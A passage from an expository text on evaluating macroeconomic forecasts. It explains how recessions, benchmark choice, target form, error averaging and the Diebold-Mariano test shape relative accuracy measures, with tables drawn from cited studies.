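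Siliverstovs (2019) looked for this effect in nowcasts, which are forecasts of the current quarter, in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*. The study re-examined two models by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino that predict growth from five or twelve monthly indicators, such as employment and retail sales. The benchmark is an autoregression on two past values of growth. The evaluation sample runs from 1985 to the third quarter of 2011 and has 107 quarters, 14 of them in recession. The table gives relative RMSEs.

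| Model and forecast date | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five indicators, start of the quarter | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Five indicators, start of the third month | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Five indicators, just after the quarter | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Twelve indicators, start of the third month | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Twelve indicators, just after the quarter | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

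For the five-indicator model's forecasts made just after the quarter ended, the 14 recession quarters accounted for about 80% of the total reduction in squared error. The improvement was 7% in expansions and 51% in recessions, so the overall figure of 23% describes neither phase well. Chauvet and Potter had already found a similar pattern for models that use only quarterly data.

The ratios are low in recessions mainly because the benchmark forecasts worse then. For forecasts made just after the quarter ended, the twelve-indicator model was about equally accurate in expansions and recessions, with RMSEs of 1.63 and 1.56 points, while the benchmark autoregression's RMSE rose from 1.69 to 3.72.

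The contrast is greater for the euro area. In *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements*, Siliverstovs (2021) compared a dynamic factor model with the historical mean of growth. The forecasts were made just after each quarter ended, when the model already had two months of data on production and exports. The MSEs for all quarters below are calculated from the published averages and the number of quarters in each phase.

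| Quarters | MSE of the mean forecast | MSE of the factor model | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 0.066 | 0.088 | 1.33 |
| Recessions, 2006–2019 | 2.146 | 0.577 | 0.27 |
| All quarters, 2006–2019 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Recessions, including 2020 | 24.482 | 9.030 | 0.37 |
| All quarters, 2006 to third quarter of 2020 | 5.86 | 2.21 | 0.38 |

Before the pandemic, the factor model's MSE was 61% lower than the mean forecast's overall, but 33% higher in expansions. Siliverstovs calls recessions a "bonanza for forecasters" and concludes that without them nobody would consider using this model.

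Adding three quarters of 2020 raised both MSEs about twelvefold but barely changed the relative MSE, which fell from 0.39 to 0.38. Those three quarters account for about 92% of the mean forecast's squared error in the longer sample. The new ratio therefore depends almost entirely on three pairs of errors, and it is close to the earlier ratio only by coincidence.

### When a calmer economy is harder to forecast

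A fall in the volatility of GDP growth usually reduces raw forecast errors, but its effect on relative errors depends on which part of the variance has fallen. Let S be the variance that a well-informed forecaster can predict and N the unpredictable variance. The forecaster's MSE is N, and the MSE of the mean forecast is S + N. The next table shows three ways the total variance can fall from 8 to 2.

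| Case | S | N | Forecaster's RMSE | Relative RMSE against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile period | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Both parts fall equally | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The predictable part falls more | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| The unpredictable part falls more | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The forecaster is more accurate in all three calm cases than in the volatile period, but the relative RMSE can stay the same, rise or fall. US data since the 1980s mostly resemble the third row.

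For inflation, the main evidence comes from Stock and Watson's *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2007). They compared forecasts for 1970–83 with forecasts for 1984–2004, estimating each model only on data up to the forecast date. The benchmark is an autoregression for the change in inflation. The table shows forecasts of average inflation over the next four quarters from a Phillips curve model that uses the unemployment rate.

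| Measure | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the autoregression, percentage points | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| RMSE of the Phillips curve forecast, percentage points | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Relative MSE | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Relative RMSE | 0.94 | 1.22 |

The Phillips curve forecast's RMSE fell by more than half, but the forecast went from being more accurate than the benchmark to being less accurate. Stock and Watson also tried eight versions that replaced unemployment with other measures, such as output growth and building permits, and the relative MSE of all eight rose from the first period to the second. They conclude that inflation became easier to forecast in that errors shrank, but harder in that it became more difficult to improve on a simple benchmark.

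They trace the change to how inflation behaves. In their model of trend and noise, the trend moves in random steps. The standard deviation of these steps was nearly 1.5 points in the 1970s and early 1980s, fell sharply in the mid-1980s and was below 0.2 by the time of the study, while the variance of the noise stayed about the same. Unemployment and output also became less variable, so they would have explained less of the movement in inflation even if their effect per point had not changed. The relative MSE estimates at this horizon are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.20.

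D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico reported a similar decline in 2006 for a range of macroeconomic variables, covering both statistical models and published forecasts. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, applied the same approach to the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The benchmark is the historical average for output growth and the average of the last four quarters for inflation, both calculated using only data available at the time. The table gives relative MSEs.

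| Target and horizon | Benchmark MSE, 1974–91 | Greenbook | Survey | Benchmark MSE, 1992–2001 | Greenbook | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, current quarter | 18.86 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 4.30 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Output growth, next quarter | 16.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.47 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Output growth, four quarters ahead | 12.14 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.48 | 1.29 | 1.06 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
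| Inflation, next quarter | 3.94 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 6.51 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.18 |

For output growth four quarters ahead, the Greenbook's MSE fell from about 9.7 to 5.8, a drop of 40%. The MSE of the benchmark, the historical average, fell by 63%, so the relative MSE rose from 0.80 to 1.29. By then the Greenbook was significantly less accurate than the benchmark. Forecasts for the current quarter were the exception, probably because forecasters already had monthly data on employment and production.

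A few quarters also have a large effect on the scores in the first period. A historical average changes little with the horizon, so its MSE for output growth should be almost the same in each row. It falls from 18.86 to 12.14 as the horizon lengthens because the first forecasts date from late 1974. The current-quarter forecasts therefore cover the deep recession of 1974–75, while the forecasts for four quarters ahead miss most of it. Part of the Greenbook's excellent score of 0.38 may come from quarters that the longer-horizon scores leave out.

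D'Agostino and Whelan attribute the loss of relative skill to lower persistence. Between the two periods, the autocorrelation of inflation fell from 0.84 to 0.32 and that of output growth from 0.27 to 0.12. If both series followed a first-order autoregression, the lowest possible RMSE one quarter ahead, relative to that of forecasting the mean, would have risen from 0.54 to 0.95 for inflation but only from 0.96 to 0.99 for output growth.

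The explanation therefore works much better for inflation than for growth. Past growth never helped much to predict future growth, so forecasters must have lost some other source of information, such as signals from interest rates or orders, or the recessions that made those signals useful. The later period contains 40 quarters and only one mild recession. D'Agostino and Whelan split the data where an influential earlier study had ended, well after the Great Moderation began, so the earlier period includes several calm years. A split in the mid-1980s might give a different contrast between the periods.

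### Forecasts since the pandemic

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, May 2026) shows how hard it is to compare ratios from before and after the pandemic. The paper introduces a machine-learning method that combines decision trees with simple linear regressions, and tests it on six US series against an autoregression on four past values. The table gives relative RMSEs for GDP growth one, two and four quarters ahead, including those of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

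| Forecast | 2007–19: 1 | 2 | 4 | 2022–25: 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGB+ | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

LGB+ appears to have lost its small advantage one quarter ahead and gained a very large one four quarters ahead. The most likely cause of the gain is a worse benchmark, because very different forecasts all improved relative to it at the same horizon. In the later period, the other seven forecasts for which the study reports ratios, which include neural networks and the survey, also have ratios above one at the two shorter horizons and below 0.9 at the longest.

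The evaluation for GDP leaves out the quarters before 2022 because extreme movements just after the pandemic would distort it, but forecasts for later quarters can still use them as inputs. To forecast the first quarter of 2022 from four quarters earlier, an autoregression on four past values uses growth from the second quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, which includes the collapse and the rebound. To forecast the same quarter from one quarter earlier, it uses only growth in 2021. The later sample has only 13 quarters, so one or two very inaccurate benchmark forecasts could produce most of the apparent gain.

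Goulet Coulombe gives a similar warning about unemployment and industrial production, where the autoregression itself broke down after the pandemic. The ratios for those series are more useful for ranking the models than for judging how good any of them is. (The paper attributes the problem to a small denominator, but a benchmark with large errors makes the denominator large.)

In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) compared the variance of GDP growth with the forecast errors of two versions of Moirai, a foundation model. Foundation models are trained on huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. The researchers drew 200 random periods of at least ten quarters from New Zealand data for 1999–2024 and plotted the variance of GDP growth in each period against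 each version's RMSE. Errors rose with variance for both versions, but faster for the larger one, and the researchers recommend the smaller one for unstable times.

Any forecaster with constant relative skill would produce a rising line, because its RMSE would be a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The study's scaled errors, which divide by the error of a no-change forecast in the same period, are more informative. For national GDP, the larger version scored 0.34 in the three years before the pandemic and 0.37 during it, so its relative accuracy barely changed. The smaller version improved from 0.52 to 0.30. Its flatter line therefore reflects weaker performance in calm years as well as better performance in the crisis.

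The 200 periods also overlap heavily, because the series has only about 100 quarters, and nearly all of the most volatile periods contain the same few pandemic quarters. The scores are surprisingly good for models that use only past growth. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the New Zealand data in training.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out extreme quarters, which can reverse a ranking of methods. *Opening the Black Box*, a study of Singapore, evaluates 26 quarterly nowcasts from 2017 to mid-2023, four of them from the pandemic. Two of its methods are the LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, and principal component regression, which condenses the predictors into a few common components.

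| Quarters and measure | LASSO | Principal component regression |
|---|---|---|
| All quarters, RMSE | 2.23 | 1.47 |
| All quarters, mean absolute error | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Four pandemic quarters, RMSE | 5.10 | 1.00 |
| Without the pandemic quarters, RMSE | 1.07 | 1.53 |

Principal component regression clearly wins when all quarters are included but clearly loses when the pandemic is left out. Its relative RMSE against an autregression on three past values is 0.42 for all quarters and 0.80 without the pandemic. Leaving out the four pandemic quarters hides the one episode in which this method was outstanding. Researchers can also abuse the choice of which quarters to call extreme, because they already know which ones hurt their model. *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy* (Siliverstovs, 2021) argues that evaluators should instead disclose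 how much these quarters influence the result.

Separate ratios for expansions and recessions keep all the data, and the weighted average given earlier shows how they combine. But the recession samples are small, for example 14 quarters in the US study and 11 in the euro area before 2020. Users also can't switch models at the right moment, because economists usually date recessions only after they have begun.

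Scoring forecasts separately for recessions and expansions can reward forecasters who have no idea when either will occur. Suppose growth is 3% in 90 quarters and −3% in ten. A forecaster who always predicts −3% is exactly right in every recession quarter, and one who always predicts 3% is exactly right in every expansion quarter. A forecaster's score in one group therefore means little without the score in the other.

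A plot of cumulated differences in squared error shows every quarter's contribution without sorting them. If bₜ is the benchmark's error in quarter t and eₜ is the model's, the plotted line is

Cₜ = (b₁² − e₁²) + (b₂² − e₂²) + … + (bₜ² − eₜ²)

The line rises when the model does better and falls when the benchmark does. Its final value is the difference between the two MSEs multiplied by the number of quarters. A steady upward slope means the model has a small but regular advantage, whereas a flat line with a few jumps means its advantage comes from a few quarters. In the 100-quarter example, the line falls by an average of 1 per ordinary quarter, jumps by 275 in each extreme quarter and ends at 452. Siliverstovs's plots for the US are mostly flat in expansions and jump in recessions.

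The line is in squared percentage points, so it doesn't show readers how far a jump moves the ratio. One very large jump also stretches the scale so much that the rest of the line looks flat. Siliverstovs therefore suggests a companion measure, which recalculates the relative MSE as quarters are added in a rearranged order. If the ordinary quarters of the example are added first, the relative MSE is 1.25 after 98 quarters, 0.86 after the first extreme quarter and 0.79 after the second.

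Another option is a loss that gives large errors less weight, such as the absolute error. If every ordinary error in the example has the same size, 2.24 points for the model and 2 for the benchmark, the ratio of mean absolute errors is 1.05. The benchmark is then more accurate, although the two extreme quarters still affect the ratio. For Singapore, the two methods tie on mean absolute error, which differs from both RMSE results.

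Changing the loss function also changes which forecast is best. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose growth has a 10% chance of being −7% and a 90% chance of being 3%. The mean is 2% and the median is 3%, so a forecaster judged by absolute errors does best to forecast 3% and ignore the risk of a deep recession.

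### Should crises count for less?

One objection to all these remedies is that people need forecasts most in a crisis. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) reflects this view by testing twelve methods for US growth on the recession of the early 1980s, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic. It makes sense for squared errors to give crises a large weight, since a miss of ten points may well do a hundred times as much damage as a miss of one. For a user whose losses grow with the square of the error, the ratio over all quarters correctly describes how useful the forecasts were in the past.

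A model's relative RMSE in past crises is a weak guide to its future performance. The 14 recession quarters in the US study come from only three recessions, and the next one may have different causes. In Singapore, principal component regression had a relative RMSE of 0.13 against the autoregression during the pandemic but 1.04 over the next two years, so it lost its advantage soon after the crisis.

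The model's advantage also depends on when the forecast is made. In US recessions, the five-indicator model's RMSE was 16% lower than the autoregression's for forecasts made at the start of the quarter and 51% lower for those made just after it ended. Much of the advantage appeared only once monthly data had already revealed the downturn. The later forecasts are still useful to a central bank, which would otherwise wait weeks for the first GDP figure, but they provide little early warning.

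A fair report gives the ratio for all quarters, the ratio for ordinary quarters only, and the share of the benchmark's squared error that comes from the other quarters. For the 100-quarter example, it would give a relative RMSE of 0.89 overall and 1.12 without the two quarters that supply 82% of the benchmark's squared error. Readers who care mainly about crises can then use the overall figure, knowing that it depends on two events.

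## Can relative errors be compared across series, countries and horizons?

Dividing a forecast's error by a standard deviation or a benchmark's error removes only the units and scale of the series. Some series are still much easier to predict than others. If the ratio is 0.8 for one country's GDP growth and 0.9 for another's unemployment rate, the difference may reflect the series more than the forecasters' skill.

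The two-sector model in *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output* (November 2026) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The table compares the model's one-quarter-ahead forecast errors with those of a first-order autoregression, excluding the pandemic quarters. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Series | Autocorrelation | Model's RMSE / standard deviation | Autoregression's RMSE / standard deviation | Model against autoregression | Autoregression against no-change |
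|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.13 | 1.014 | 0.992 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Private consumption growth | 0.06 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Investment growth | −0.45 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Government consumption growth | −0.13 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Employment growth | −0.21 | 1.013 | 0.979 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Informality rate (transformed level) | 0.99 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

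Relative to the standard deviation, the model did best on the informality rate, with a ratio of 0.15 compared with 1.01 for GDP growth. But informality was also the series on which it did worst against the autoregression, with an RMSE 25% higher. The autoregression was slightly more accurate than the model for GDP growth too.

The autoregression's ratios almost exactly match the values that √(1 − ρ²), the one-quarter formula for such models, gives for each autocorrelation. They describe how persistent the series are and contain no further information about forecasting skill.

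Dividing by the error of the no-change forecast also removes the units, but it reverses the ranking. Investment growth now looks easiest to forecast because its no-change forecast is poor, and the informality rate looks hardest because its no-change forecast is excellent.

### Levels and growth rates

Relative errors depend on the form of the target, even when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose GDP grows by an average of 0.75% a quarter with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a forecaster always predicts zero growth. The forecaster's RMSE is √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 points, or 1.25 times the standard deviation of growth. Always predicting average growth would have given an RMSE of 1 point.

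Now express the same forecasts as forecasts of the logarithm of GDP. Over T quarters, a trend that rises by g each quarter has a variance of

g²(T² − 1) / 12

For 100 quarters, this gives a standard deviation of about 22%, so the same RMSE of 1.25 points produces a ratio of about 0.06. With 200 quarters, the ratio is about 0.03. The ratio tends to zero as the sample grows, even though the forecasts don't improve, because the mean of the whole sample is a very poor forecast of a series with a trend.

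This can happen without a steady trend, as with the random walk discussed earlier. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, gives the example of share prices, whose level is "predictable" only in the sense that it will be close to its last value. The Colombian informality rate is similar. The autoregression's RMSE is almost the same as that of the no-change forecast, whose error is the quarterly change. The model's RMSE is therefore 0.15 times the standard deviation of the level but about 1.25 times the typical quarterly change.

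A forecast of the log level one quarter ahead is the latest log level plus forecast growth, so the level and growth forecasts have the same error. Their relative errors can differ only because of the denominator. The relative MSE is the same for both if they are compared with the same benchmark forecast. No-change forecasts of the level and of growth are different benchmarks, because the first implies zero growth and the second repeats the latest growth rate.

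Further ahead, the numerator changes too. The error in the log level after h quarters is the sum of the h errors in quarterly growth, so errors in the same direction accumulate and errors in opposite directions cancel. This can change which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose forecaster A predicts growth 0.5 points too high every quarter and makes additional random errors with a variance of 1. Forecaster B has no bias but random errors with a variance of 1.5. If the random errors are uncorrelated across quarters, the MSEs are

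growth in quarter h: 1.25 for A and 1.5 for B

log level after h quarters: h + 0.25h² for A and 1.5h for B

| Quarters ahead | Relative RMSE of A against B, growth | Relative RMSE of A against B, log level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 1.41 |

A forecasts growth in any single quarter more accurately than B, but B more accurately forecasts the size of the economy in two years.

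Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, made this problem well known. They showed that one method can have the lower mean squared error in levels and the higher one in differences, even though the two versions of the model are equivalent. They proposed a measure that gives the same result for both versions. It is the determinant of the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the errors at all horizons up to h. For eight quarters in the example above, the determinant is 3 for A and about 26 for B, whether the errors are in growth or in log levels.

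A thus scores better on the measure, but anyone who needs the level of GDP in two years should prefer B, whose RMSE is 29% lower. Armstrong and Fildes (1995) replied in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that a choice based on invariance ignores other important criteria, and that the simulations supporting the measure had no obvious relation to real data. Hendry later called the case for invariance "not compelling" and wrote that a forecast should be evaluated by how well it serves its purpose. That seems right. A finance ministry that needs the level of tax revenue in two years should compare errors in levels, whereas errors in growth are more relevant to a central bank worried about the next quarter.

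### How far ahead forecasts have content

Forecast content, the share of the mean forecast's MSE that a method removes, also depends on the form of the target. Galbraith and Tkacz estimated it for US and Canadian series with data from 1969 to 2004. They used autoregressions, factor models that condense up to 229 series into a few factors, and averages of the two types of forecast. They then recorded the longest horizon at which the best method still had content.

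Forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were useful one quarter ahead, or two at most. One quarter ahead, the best method reduced the MSE by at least 10% in Canada and by at least 5% but less than 10% in the US. Two quarters ahead, the reduction was at least 2% in both countries, and beyond that it was smaller. These results somewhat overstate forecast skill, because the researchers chose the best method after seeing how each had performed. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* also found that factor models improved forecasts of output growth at short horizons but did not extend the maximum useful horizon.

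Galbraith and Tkacz found that inflation, measured over either one month or twelve, still had content of at least 10% at 36 months, the longest horizon they tested. At any given horizon, the content was higher for 12-month inflation because successive values share eleven months of price changes. The researchers warn that a lasting shift in average inflation during the sample may have exaggerated how far ahead inflation has content.

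For GDP, they used only quarterly growth. For year-on-year growth, the fill-in forecast described earlier has positive content up to three quarters ahead, even if quarterly growth is completely unpredictable.

Published studies often forecast much further ahead. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about 80 studies and found that the median longest horizon for US GDP was eight quarters, with one study going to 40. They do not consider this an error in itself, since users may need long-range figures and a good forecaster will give a forecast close to the mean. But a study that averages its relative errors over eight horizons will mostly cover horizons at which GDP growth forecasts have little or no content. The same average for inflation or the trade balance would include much more predictable outcomes.

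### The IMF's comparison of countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for nearly all its member countries twice a year, for the current year and the next five. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined those for 2004–17. Forecasts for advanced economies had the lowest RMSEs, with a median of about 0.7 percentage points for current-year forecasts made in the autumn and about 1.8 points for next-year forecasts made in the spring. For emerging and developing countries that export fuel, the median was close to 2 points for the current year and about 3.7 points three to five years ahead.

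To allow for the difficulty of forecasting each country, they divided the squared errors by those of a simple historical average, updated each year:

U = sum of (outcome − forecast)² / sum of (outcome − historical average)²

They call this Theil's U, but it has no square root and does not use a no-change forecast. It is the relative MSE against a real-time mean. (The paper describes it as the share of the variance that the forecasts predicted, but it is the share that they missed.)

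The ranking by U was completely different from the ranking by RMSE. Fuel exporters had the least accurate forecasts by RMSE but some of the lowest, and therefore best, values of U. For advanced economies, the median U had already reached one for next-year forecasts made in the spring. Across all countries, U was below about 0.4 in three-quarters of cases for autumn forecasts of the current year, when the IMF's economists had data for at least half the year. Three to five years ahead, the median was only slightly below one, so the historical average was more accurate for nearly half the countries.

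Celasun and colleagues consider U a fairer basis than RMSE for comparing countries. An RMSE of 2 points would be poor for a very stable economy but impressive for one in which growth swings between −5% and 10%, and U adjusts for this difference. But U measures difficulty only by the error of the historical average, and a volatile economy can still be predictable. If a government announces a large increase in oil production for next year, growth will be far from its average and easy to foresee. Forecasters of that country will have a low U without being any better than those who cover a stable economy.

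High variance also makes systematic errors look less important. Suppose the IMF's forecasts are half a point too optimistic for each of two countries, which adds 0.25 to both MSEs. If the historical average has an RMSE of 1.8 points in the first country and 3.7 in the second, the bias adds 0.08 to U in the first and 0.02 in the second. Bias of this size did occur at longer horizons, where the median country's growth was about half a point lower than forecast three to five years ahead.

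Comparisons over time have the same problem. Between 1990–2003 and 2004–17, the RMSE of next-year forecasts fell for more than half of the advanced economies, but their U rose in most cases. US forecasts after the mid-1980s also had smaller errors but worse relative accuracy.

The main results also exclude 2009 and years with major natural disasters or cross-border conflicts. Including 2009 would probably lower U for current-year forecasts, because by that autumn forecasters knew about much of the collapse, which the historical average would have missed entirely. For forecasts made before the crisis, including it would tend to pull U towards one, because both the IMF and the historical average would have been badly wrong.

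### Averaging ratios

Studies of many countries or series usually report an average ratio, and the choice of average can decide the result. Suppose forecaster A has an RMSE of 1 point in a calm country, where B has 2, and 20 points in a very volatile country, where B has 10. The relative RMSEs of A against B are 0.5 and 2.

| Summary | A against B | B against A |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two ratios | 1.25 | 1.25 |
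| Geometric mean of the two ratios | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of the RMSEs over both countries together | 1.96 | 0.51 |

If one forecaster's errors are twice another's on one series and half on a second, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25 whichever forecaster is the benchmark, so each appears 25% worse than the other. This happens because a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, so a doubling of errors raises the mean more than a halving lowers it. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, use the same pair of ratios to show that arithmetic averaging favours the benchmark.

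The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the ratios and then converts the result back, so a halving and a doubling cancel. It also gives consistent results for relative RMSE and relative MSE. Relative RMSEs of 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, as do the corresponding relative MSEs of 0.25 and 4. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 for the relative RMSEs but 2.13 for the relative MSEs, which corresponds to a relative RMSE of 1.46.

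Pooling the errors before dividing avoids averaging ratios, but the result depends almost entirely on the volatile country. This suits a user for whom a one-point error is equally harmful in either country, but it is a poor summary of how the forecasters compare in a typical country.

A single ratio close to zero can also distort the geometric mean, because its logarithm is a large negative number. If a method has a ratio of 1.2 for nine series and 0.01 for a tenth, the geometric mean is 0.74, even though the method did worse than the benchmark on nine of the ten series. A trending level could produce such a ratio if the benchmark forecast is its historical average. Davydenko and Fildes suggest leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of values when the distribution has extremes. In a study of only a few countries, printing all the ratios is simpler.

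Armstrong and Collopy recommended taking the geometric mean of the ratios of individual absolute errors, with the no-change forecast as the benchmark. This limits the influence of extreme errors, but it can also change which forecaster appears better on a single series. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods whose errors have the same variance and the same RMSE. One has normally distributed errors, while the other is usually closer to the outcome but occasionally misses by a very large amount. The geometric mean favours the second method, with a ratio of 0.69 against the first. For GDP growth, the very large misses would probably come in crises, and this measure would give them much less weight than RMSE does.

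### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* to avoid dividing by individual errors:

MASE = average of |outcome − forecast| / average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the training data

The denominator of the MASE is zero only if the series never changed in the training data. Since the denominator comes from earlier data, the MASE also works when there is only one forecast to evaluate. Ratios of individual errors are much less stable, and Hyndman and Koehler note that the distribution of these ratios has no defined mean.

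The MASE is hard to interpret for a volatile target because it can change with the target's volatility even when the forecaster does nothing differently. If quarterly GDP growth is normally distributed with no autocorrelation, a mean forecast has a MASE of about 0.71, because the no-change forecast has larger errors on average. The mean forecast's MASE rises to 1.41 if the standard deviation of growth doubles after the training period, and falls to 0.35 if it halves.

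MASE is also difficult to compare across horizons, because its denominator is always a one-step error. For a random walk, errors four periods ahead are on average twice as large as errors one period ahead, so even the best possible four-period forecast has a MASE of about 2. If GDP growth had no autocorrelation, a MASE of 2 at the same horizon would mean errors nearly three times as large as those from forecasting the mean.

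Davydenko and Fildes add that averaging the MASE over many series amounts to taking an arithmetic mean of relative errors, which overrates the benchmark. Short series can also have very small denominators and produce extreme values. Their alternative, which they first proposed in 2013, is the average relative mean absolute error. For each series i, divide the method's mean absolute error by the benchmark's over the same periods to get rᵢ. Then take the geometric mean, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts nᵢ:

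average relative error = exp( (n₁ ln r₁ + n₂ ln r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …) )

They tested it on 412 series of monthly product sales to see whether experts' adjustments had improved a computer's forecasts. By this measure, the adjustments reduced errors by an average of 10%. The mean absolute percentage error, a popular measure that divides each error by the outcome, rose from 48% to 57%, which suggests that the adjustments made the forecasts worse. For upward adjustments alone, the new measure showed a 4% improvement, while the MASE stayed at 0.97.

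Both errors in rᵢ cover the same periods, so a change in volatility after the training period no longer distorts the scale. The geometric mean also treats gains and losses symmetrically. With only one forecast per series, however, the measure becomes the geometric mean of individual error ratios and has the faults described above. Davydenko and Fildes consider this effect negligible when there are more than about five forecasts per series.

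Neither measure solves the problem of unpredictable variance. If a forecaster removes half of the benchmark's avoidable error in every country, the relative RMSE is 0.87 where the unpredictable variance is 1 and 0.975 where it is 9, as in the earlier example. The geometric mean is then 0.89 in a study of three calm countries and one volatile one, and 0.95 in a study of one calm country and three volatile ones. A reader who compared the two studies would conclude that the first forecaster was better, although the studies differ only in their choice of countries.

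Comparing two methods for the same countries, periods and horizons is safer. Dividing one method's geometric mean relative error by the other's gives the geometric mean of the ratios of their errors, so the benchmark cancels and cannot affect the ranking. With arithmetic means, a different benchmark can change which method ranks first.

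## When does a ratio differ from one by more than chance?

Two forecasts that are equally accurate in the long run will almost never have a ratio of exactly one over a particular 50 or 100 quarters. How far chance moves the ratio depends on the number of quarters and on how similar the two sets of errors are. Suppose both sets are normally distributed with the same variance and no autocorrelation, and have a correlation of c with each other. Over n quarters, the standard error of the relative MSE is then roughly

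2√((1 − c²) / n)

The table shows how low the relative RMSE must be to differ from one at the 5% level. Equally accurate forecasts would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

| Correlation of errors | 50 quarters | 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A relative RMSE of 0.95 over 50 quarters could therefore be strong evidence or noise, and a reader can't tell which from the ratio alone.

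A volatile target makes real differences harder to detect. In the earlier example, the forecast had an avoidable error A_f of 0.5 and the benchmark an avoidable error A_b of 1.0, so their MSEs differed by 0.5 whatever the unpredictable variance N. But the variance of the quarterly difference in squared errors grows with N. It equals 4N(A_f + A_b) + 2A_f² + 2A_b² if all parts of the errors are normal and uncorrelated. The last column gives the number of quarters at which the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. Even with that many quarters, an evaluator has only about an even chance of finding the difference significant.

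| Unpredictable variance N | Relative RMSE | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 131 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 407 |
| 9 | 0.975 | 868 |

The last row would take 217 years of GDP data. Extreme quarters add to the problem. If two forecasts are equally accurate in 98 of 100 quarters and one is more accurate by the same amount in each of the remaining two, the average difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, however large that amount is.

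### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected squared errors. The test needs only the two sets of errors, so it also works for surveys whose panelists' forecasting methods are unknown.

The first step is to subtract the forecast's squared error from the benchmark's in each quarter:

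dₜ = bₜ² − eₜ²

The average of these differences, d̄, is the benchmark's MSE minus the forecast's. The next step is to estimate their long-run variance, which allows for autocorrelation. If γₖ is the autocovariance of dₜ at a lag of k quarters, and γ₀ is its variance, then for forecasts h quarters ahead

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

In large samples, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic has a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis of equal forecast accuracy is true, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

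In the six-quarter example from the start, the differences against the no-change forecast are 0.36, 1.44, 0.84, 0, 0.84 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.72 and their variance is 0.2016. The forecasts are for one quarter ahead, so V is just this variance, and DM is 0.72 / √(0.2016/6) = 3.9.

With few observations, researchers usually apply a correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997. They multiply DM by

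√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

and take the critical value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Here this gives 3.6, compared with a critical value of 2.57. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecasts. Against the sample mean, the same calculation gives −1.2, so the forecasts were less accurate than a constant, though not significantly. (Six quarters are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test.) A significant result against a weak benchmark is no better evidence of foresight than a low ratio against it.

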